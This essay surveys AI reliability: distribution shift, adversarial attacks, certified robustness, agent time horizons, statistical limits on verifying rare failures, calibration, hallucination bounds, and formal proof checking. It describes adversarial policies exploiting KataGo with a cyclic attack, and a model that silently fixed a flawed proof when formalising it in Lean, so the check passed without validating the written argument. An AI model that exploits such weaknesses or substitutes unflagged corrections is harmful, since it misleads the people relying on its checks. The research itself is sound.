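Even a grader that never makes a mistake scores only the answers that come up in training. Suppose a model is always right on 99% of the requests it gets, and wrong one time in ten on the other 1%, which involve an unusual file format. Its overall error rate is 0.1%. If a new customer uses that format for half of its requests, the same model has an error rate of 5% for that customer. Someone who knows which files the model misreads can send only those and make it fail every time.

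The customer's requests are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most c times the error rate in testing. The unusual format went from 1% of requests to 50%, so c is 50, and the error rate rose by exactly that factor. The error rate in testing puts no limit on the error rate for kinds of input that never came up in testing.

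### A flaw that small inputs hide

Inputs can differ from the training data just by being larger. *Attention at Absolute Zero* studies networks that find the highest-priority item in a set. Networks with ordinary attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information, learned to do this on sets of at most 16 items. On sets of 4,096, the published version was right only 22.6% of the time.

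One cause, found in retrained copies, was that the network's score for an item depended slightly on the item's class as well as its priority, by a few thousandths of the priority range. If priorities are spread evenly, the top two items in a set of 16 are about 59 thousandths apart on average, so the flaw rarely changes the answer. In a set of 4,096 they are about 0.24 thousandths apart, so the flaw often determines the answer. Training didn't remove the flaw because it hardly ever caused a wrong answer during training.

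A redesigned network that compares priorities directly was also trained on sets of at most 16 items, and it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. It learned from final answers alone, so feedback on small inputs can produce a rule that works on much larger ones. But its design suits tasks that depend on comparisons, and it did worse on some tasks that need arithmetic or counting.

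### Proofs for inputs of every size

The same work tested small trained networks, called blocks, on family relations. Each context contains statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the question is whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model with 7 billion parameters, working alone, did no better than chance on contexts of 64 statements or more. In another setup, the model only read the individual sentences and a block linked them together. Although the block had trained on contexts of at most 16 statements, this setup answered every test question correctly, on contexts of up to 1,000 statements.

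The blocks are simple enough for a proof to cover longer contexts too. A block keeps a few yes-or-no facts about each pair of names and updates them in repeated passes, called loops. A fact can turn on but never off, so a finite table describes everything the block does. A program uses the table to check two things:

- The block never wrongly says yes. Every context whose answer is no corresponds to one small template, and if the block says no on the template, it says no on all of them.
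- The block says yes in time. If doubling the length of a chain of statements adds only one loop, the loops needed grow with the logarithm of the length, and the program checks that they stay within the number allowed.

In 23 of 28 training runs, the block learned its task, and the checks proved all 23 blocks correct at every size. Lean also checked the proofs for nine of them, although ordinary software had extracted the tables from the networks.

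The checks rejected the other five blocks. One of these needed two loops for each statement in a chain, so a chain of four took eight loops when the block was allowed seven, and a chain of 100 took 200 when it was allowed 11. This is the block mentioned earlier that got all 3,000 random contexts right when left to run until it settled. When its answers were read after the allowed number of loops, it got only four of them wrong, an error rate of 0.13% that might have seemed acceptable even though the block failed on chains of four or more statements.

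The proofs cover only contexts without cycles, in which nobody is their own ancestor, and questions about two different people. They also assume that the language model read the sentences correctly, which it did for all but two of 24,192. Outside these conditions, even proven blocks can give different answers. When the question was whether someone was their own ancestor, six of the 20 proven family-relation blocks always output yes, one never did, and 13 did so only if a statement also mentioned that person. A large language model has no comparable table that a program could check in full, so this kind of proof is currently possible only for a small part of a larger system.

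### Inputs chosen to cause failure

An attacker chooses the inputs on which a model does worst, so the average error rate says little about how well it will hold up. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, divided the methods for improving worst-case behaviour into three groups:

- Adversarial training uses an adversary to search for inputs that make the model fail, then trains the model on them.
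- Transparency means looking inside the network for conditions under which it would fail.
- Verification means proving that no input can make the model violate a specification.

The adversary can be another model or a person. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested adversarial training on a language generation task and built a tool to help people find failures.

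Adversarial training can miss failures. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. Searching a thousand times as long would find only about ten more failures, and use after deployment may amount to a far longer search than the developers' own. Verification requires a specification, and the network's complexity makes it harder. Christiano thought transparency was less promising for ordinary mistakes, the main concern here, than for failures in which a model actively uses its abilities for the wrong purpose. He considered all three approaches difficult but had seen no convincing reason to give up on any of them.

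Go is an unusually clean test of adversarial training because the rules determine who wins, so the grading has no errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent's best-known method, the cyclic attack, exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. It could beat KataGo even when the program's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

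KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its training games from such positions. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent, but researchers then trained new opponents. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), one won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that made 4,096 visits per move. A later opponent won 56% against the May 2024 version, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training and made 65,536 visits per move. A human expert could reproduce these attacks.

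The two win rates show that passing a test against known attacks gave KataGo little protection against new ones. Because each rate comes from a different opponent, they don't show whether KataGo became harder to beat. The special positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of its training games, so a larger effort might have worked. Most people who ask a model for a sorting function aren't trying to make it fail, so this weakness matters less there than in a payment system, where a thief can keep trying inputs until one works.

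### Certified robustness

Researchers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will change an image classifier's answer. They can then rely on this proof, called a certificate of robustness, instead of searching for attacks.

One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label with probability p, which is more than half. The answer then stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

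R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is less than half of one brightness level out of 255. Software can only estimate p by sampling, so in practice the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

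More noise can protect against larger changes, but it also hides detail that the network needs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved this formula in 2019, tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A smoothed network labeled 67% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. They could certify that a correct label would stay the same under any change smaller than 0.5 for only 49% of the pictures.

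The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, not that the label is correct. A network that labels a cat as a dog can be certified to keep doing so. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotating the picture or using a different camera if that changes the image by more than R.

### Many steps in a row

A model can fail a long task even when every step is familiar and nobody is attacking it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37%. For an even chance of getting 1,000 steps right, p must be about 99.93%, or one mistake in roughly 1,400 steps. Meyerson and colleagues needed voting at every step to complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi.

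Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long it takes a human, and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t ≈ 0.32T, so an agent should manage 80% success on tasks about a third as long.

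The usual objection is that models notice and repair their mistakes, so one bad step needn't ruin the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) partly supports this. Based on transcripts of failed runs, it reports that newer models adapt to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which often repeated an action that didn't work.

Repairing mistakes doesn't necessarily stop errors from compounding. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them before they do any harm, 0.1% of steps still have a mistake that isn't repaired in time. The model completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. With this fixed repair rate, it can handle tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with task length. To do better, the model must become less likely to fail as the task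 goes on, or have a final check that catches mistakes from any step.

### What the time horizons show

METR's measurements directly test whether the hazard is constant. METR runs each agent on tasks with a known human completion time, either measured or estimated by experts, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

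In the original paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a ratio of about three. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a larger gap for that model, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Success rates therefore fall earlier than Ord's model predicts and then decline more slowly. In 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard and concluded that an agent's hazard probably declines as a task goes on, which would be consistent with models recovering from their mistakes.

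Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its hazard is constant within each task, but its overall success rate is about 51% at 80 minutes and still 46% at 160 minutes. By 80 minutes it has failed nearly all the difficult tasks, so most of its successes come from the easy ones. This makes its hazard appear to fall over time.

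Comparing repeated short runs with a single long run can show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard falls during a task, the two short runs are harder, because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice. If it rises, the single long run is harder.

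In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the short runs were clearly harder. For the leading models, two successes on a task were typically about as hard as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, as one would expect if errors compound, but it could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. The evidence also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the result disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

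The repeated runs show that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore describes most individual tasks poorly. Rerunning the agent often gives the same result, just as repeated votes can repeat a shared error.

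The success rates OpenAI reports for its own research work also fall more slowly with task length than simple compounding would suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length would square the success rate, from 46% to about 21%. But the agents' success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing software for running models, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the slower decline.

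### How far the horizons reach now

The 50% horizon has grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring it. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success is harder to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff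 considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that these horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. It estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. METR's chart gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Part of the difference is that METR's times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the work, whereas an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a four-hour task would take the expert 24 minutes, which is much closer to the companies' figures but still longer.

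Even on METR's own tasks, a model is far from reliable at its 50% horizon. The table takes a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks and shows how long a task it could manage at higher success rates. The middle column assumes Ord's constant hazard. The last column uses the curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^0.7), where s sets the scale. The exponent is within the range that one analyst, Fergus Hamilton, fitted to the best models.

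| Success rate | Constant hazard | Curve with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 13 seconds |

The two curves are fairly close at 80%, where METR has data, but differ by a factor of about 16 at 99.9%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

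However, METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the model's successors would reach 99% success on 40-hour tasks after about 22 months with a constant hazard, or 31 months with the other curve. They would reach 99.9% after nearly three years or about four, respectively.

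## How much reliability can be known without checking each answer

METR has too few test tasks to publish a 99% horizon, and anyone who wants to rely on a model's record faces the same problem. A model may already make few enough mistakes for a payment system, but the bank needs evidence of that before it stops checking the answers. It needs more test tasks to get that evidence when it can tolerate fewer errors.

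### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets n requests right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The PAC bound gives the same number when H contains only one function. The last column of the table is calculated for a person who takes ten minutes to grade an answer and works 2,000 hours a year.

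| Failure rate to establish | Failure-free answers needed | Grading by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250,000 years |

These are minimums. A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. If a developer tests 100 versions of a model that each fail once in 1,000 requests, about five will get through 3,000 requests without a failure. A developer who releases whichever version passes has therefore learned much less than the bound suggests.

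### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers dealt with these numbers long before language models existed. Civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years and would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

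They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began by considering every failure rate λ equally plausible. The observer's belief about λ then has density t₀ · e^(−λt₀), and the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

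∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ · e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million failure-free hours must have more or less expected them before the test.

The last errors are so hard to remove partly because testers find and fix frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fine-tuning on feedback also removes a model's frequent errors first.

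Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could work. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. This didn't help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. But a model that a hospital consults once a day is much closer to this case, provided that something can grade about 400 million answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt had moved to the test oracle, the part of the test that decides whether each output is right. If the oracle accepts a particular wrong answer every time, more tests won't reveal the error.

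Neither pair of researchers concluded that critical software was hopeless. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper suggests designing the larger system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach. They never credited safety software with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest. By the rule of three, a test of 30,000 demands without a failure can establish that rate.

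### The miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take them about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

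Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

Less serious events are far easier to measure. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The fleet could drive that far in nine weeks. The rule of three is therefore a serious obstacle only for rare failures. For the search aid in the first section, a few thousand graded answers would be enough.

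### What survives a retraining

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini repeated this condition while defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. *Certified Control* (2021) puts it more strongly, arguing that any change to a car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles it has driven.

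Because a model uses the same parameters for every request, fine-tuning meant to fix its handling of dates can change how it sorts lists. Littlewood and Strigini warned in a 1993 paper that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Their warning was about ordinary software, where engineers can at least see which lines changed.

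Replacing models every few months limits how low a failure rate anyone can establish for each model. Suppose a company sends a model 10,000 requests a day and replaces it after four months. Even if someone checked all 1.2 million answers and found no mistakes, the company could claim only that the failure rate was below one in 400,000, and it couldn't claim that until the day it retired the model.

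The developer's record with earlier updates helps a little. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten updates that all met the target, the chance that the eleventh does is 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 updates without a failure.

After a substantial change, evaluators can often reuse parts of the test, such as task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs (*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, 2026).

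Conservative Bayesian inference tries to carry over more than this. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which nobody can really justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask for one modest belief instead, then use whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable result. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before testing, that a model fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and wants to establish a rate below one in 1,000. The worst prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After n failure-free answers, the assessor's confidence is at least

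0.8(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.8(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 answers, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. The difference comes entirely from the 80%, which needs its own evidence.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

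In that example, only the car's surroundings change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a new version, and the assessor needs grounds for believing it is no worse than the old one. Weather records can support such a belief about summer, but no comparable record exists for a model's parameters. Repeating the old tests would reveal a large decline, but not a rise in failures from one in a million to one in 100,000.

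Another approach limits the harm from early failures while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a vehicle in stages, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. A developer could likewise send a new model only 1% of requests at first, but someone would still have to check the same number of answers.

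### Calibration

If nobody can establish that a model almost never fails, it might be enough for the model to know when it may be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that for every level c,

Pr[the answer is right | the model's confidence is c] = c.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to trust. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and gives a confidence of 90% for every answer. Another gives 99.9% for four-fifths of its answers and about 50% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated and right about 90% of the time. But out of 1,000 answers, a user who keeps only the second model's confident ones gets 800 with about one mistake. The first model's answers can't be filtered this way because they all have the same confidence. The second model has better discrimination, which means its confidence better separates right answers from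 wrong ones.

A confidence of 99.9% implies a failure rate of one in 1,000, so the rule of three applies to it too. To confirm it, somebody has to check at least 3,000 answers given with that confidence, and further answers after the next retraining.

### Why calibrated models make things up

Calibration can even conflict with accuracy. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often certain models state falsehoods. In simplified form, it is

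rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 documents, each giving one person's birthday, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear in only one document. The Good-Turing estimate uses this share, 20%, as the chance that the next document will give the birthday of someone who isn't in the training data. A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if statements it produces with similar probability are, taken together, as common in its output as in real documents. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be birthdays of people who aren't in the training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

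The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out two further limits. The theorem covers only a model that writes without a prompt, and it counts a statement as true only if the statement belongs to the source of the training documents. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states a fact that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

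Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to models that answer prompts. For a single prompt, their bound is

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

- g is the probability that the model's answer is wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers that the model could give.
- c is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort valid answers from wrong ones. Half the answers to be sorted are valid ones from the training distribution and half are wrong ones picked at random. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
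- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to answers above that cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof adds up the two kinds of sorting error. Each wrong answer above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of wrong answers above it can't exceed the probability the model gives to those answers. The share of valid examples below the cut-off is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to all answers below it, and valid answers account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability. Each half of the mixture has a weight of one half, so the two shares add up to 2c. This gives 2c ≤ g + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

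A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a perfectly calibrated model has a 10% error rate in sorting right dates from wrong ones, at least 19.7% of its answers must be wrong. When a model can easily tell right answers from wrong ones, its sorting error is close to zero, and the bound allows an error rate of zero in its answers. The bound therefore seriously limits reliability on obscure facts, but not on tasks like putting a list in order, where the model can learn a rule.

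The bound also depends on δ being small. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave these answers too much or too little probability overall could fit its training text better by correcting that. Fine-tuning on feedback doesn't tend to do this, so the bound doesn't show that a fine-tuned model must make mistakes.

A model can avoid errors under both bounds by abstaining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a table and responds "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood. It is badly miscalibrated as a model of text, since people write "I don't know" much less often, so δ is large and the bound no longer forces any errors. Its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense. Abstaining leaves some questions unanswered, and a model will do it only if training penalises a wrong answer more than a refusal, as in the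 earlier example of losing nine points for a mistake.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

The method needs n questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on. Each question gets a score that is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new question, it returns every answer that would score at or below the cut-off.

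Suppose there are nine such questions, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90, and the user wants 80% coverage. The cut-off is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.55, so the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 45%. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 47% and 3%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one answer 95%, the set contains only that answer.

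If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. This proof holds for any model, so a poor model has the same guarantee but produces larger sets.

High coverage takes as much data as the rule of three implies. The method needs at least 999 questions with known answers for 99.9% coverage, and nearly a billion for a one-in-a-billion error rate. With fewer questions, it has to return every possible answer to guarantee that coverage.

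Coverage is also an average over questions. If 90% of questions are easy and the set contains the right answer 99% of the time on those, coverage is still 90% overall when it contains the right answer to only 9% of the hard ones:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90.

The guarantee can hold on average across all questions even when the set returned for a hard question probably doesn't contain the correct answer. Accepting only answers that are alone in their sets doesn't solve this, because the guarantee doesn't apply separately to single-answer sets. Developers can calibrate the method separately for groups they define beforehand, such as questions about payments, if they have enough graded examples from each. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input and still return usefully small sets in general.

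### How consistent and self-aware current models are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured several of these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, repeating every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail.

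The study uses twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, a model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The details are more mixed:

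- Consistency remained low, so models often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models.
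- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it didn't, and in some of the newest models it got worse.
- Recent models broke the rules of their tasks much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The result for discrimination matters most, because abstention depends on it. Some of the other results are weaker evidence of correctness. A model that fails every attempt at every task has perfect outcome consistency, and one that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five becomes less consistent, even though it is far more useful. The overall score can therefore rise slowly while errors fall sharply.

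The measurements have limits too. Two benchmarks, each run in one way, can't represent everything that agents do, and 26 tasks is a small number. The researchers measured confidence by asking each model to rate its own work afterwards, and they had another model judge rule violations. An audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, calibration improved markedly, because errors in the answer key had made some models look overconfident.

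The remaining unpredictability matters less when a person checks the answer before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants that were still unreliable because they could review the code first. With similar review, an agent that handles 90% of requests correctly and gives no warning about the rest can be useful. If it issues refunds on its own, a customer may be the first to notice a mistake.

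## What a formal proof does and does not guarantee

An agent that issued only refunds it could prove correct wouldn't need a person to review each one. Its specification might require the refund to equal the price of the ticket, and the ticket to be refundable. Even then, the customer gets the right amount only if three things are true:

- The specification says what the airline meant.
- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
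- The assumptions behind the proof match the world. For example, the database has to contain the price that the customer actually paid.

If any of these is false, the refund can be wrong although the checker accepted its proof.

### A correct proof of something else

Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, so an AI system has to translate them before Lean can check them. OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI used AI to translate this proof for Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that Lean's acceptance of the formal version doesn't show that the written argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

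Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a faulty proof of it. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. It also treats x − 1 as if it were never negative. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. Lean accepted the model's proof, but the model had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the written argument was sound.

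This can happen because such systems never compare the formal proof with the written one. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts that it proves the theorem. Lean checks every line of the formal proof but not the written one, so errors in the written proof can go undetected, just as flawed reasoning can when a grader checks only the final answer.

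The mismatch in OpenAI's paper is smaller. One lemma concerns an operator N, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and a periodic function F of two variables. It limits the size of N⁻¹F, the function that N turns into F. The paper and the Lean version give different limits:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest value of G and its derivatives up to order r, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper's proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version uses m + 5.

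Both arguments split F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about |k|, while each extra derivative of F lowers the bound on the wave's size by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms that shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the terms of that size add up to about 1/r², and the full sum is finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative, so it establishes a weaker estimate and doesn't confirm the one in the paper.

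Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on pressure whose Lean version has a different formula and a different argument. When they raised their concern about each passage with GPT-6 Astra, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes.

They don't call the theorem false, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They accept that a Lean proof establishes a theorem if someone has translated its statement faithfully. The missing derivative matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, but a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore it, because Lean accepted the theorem without the stronger estimate.

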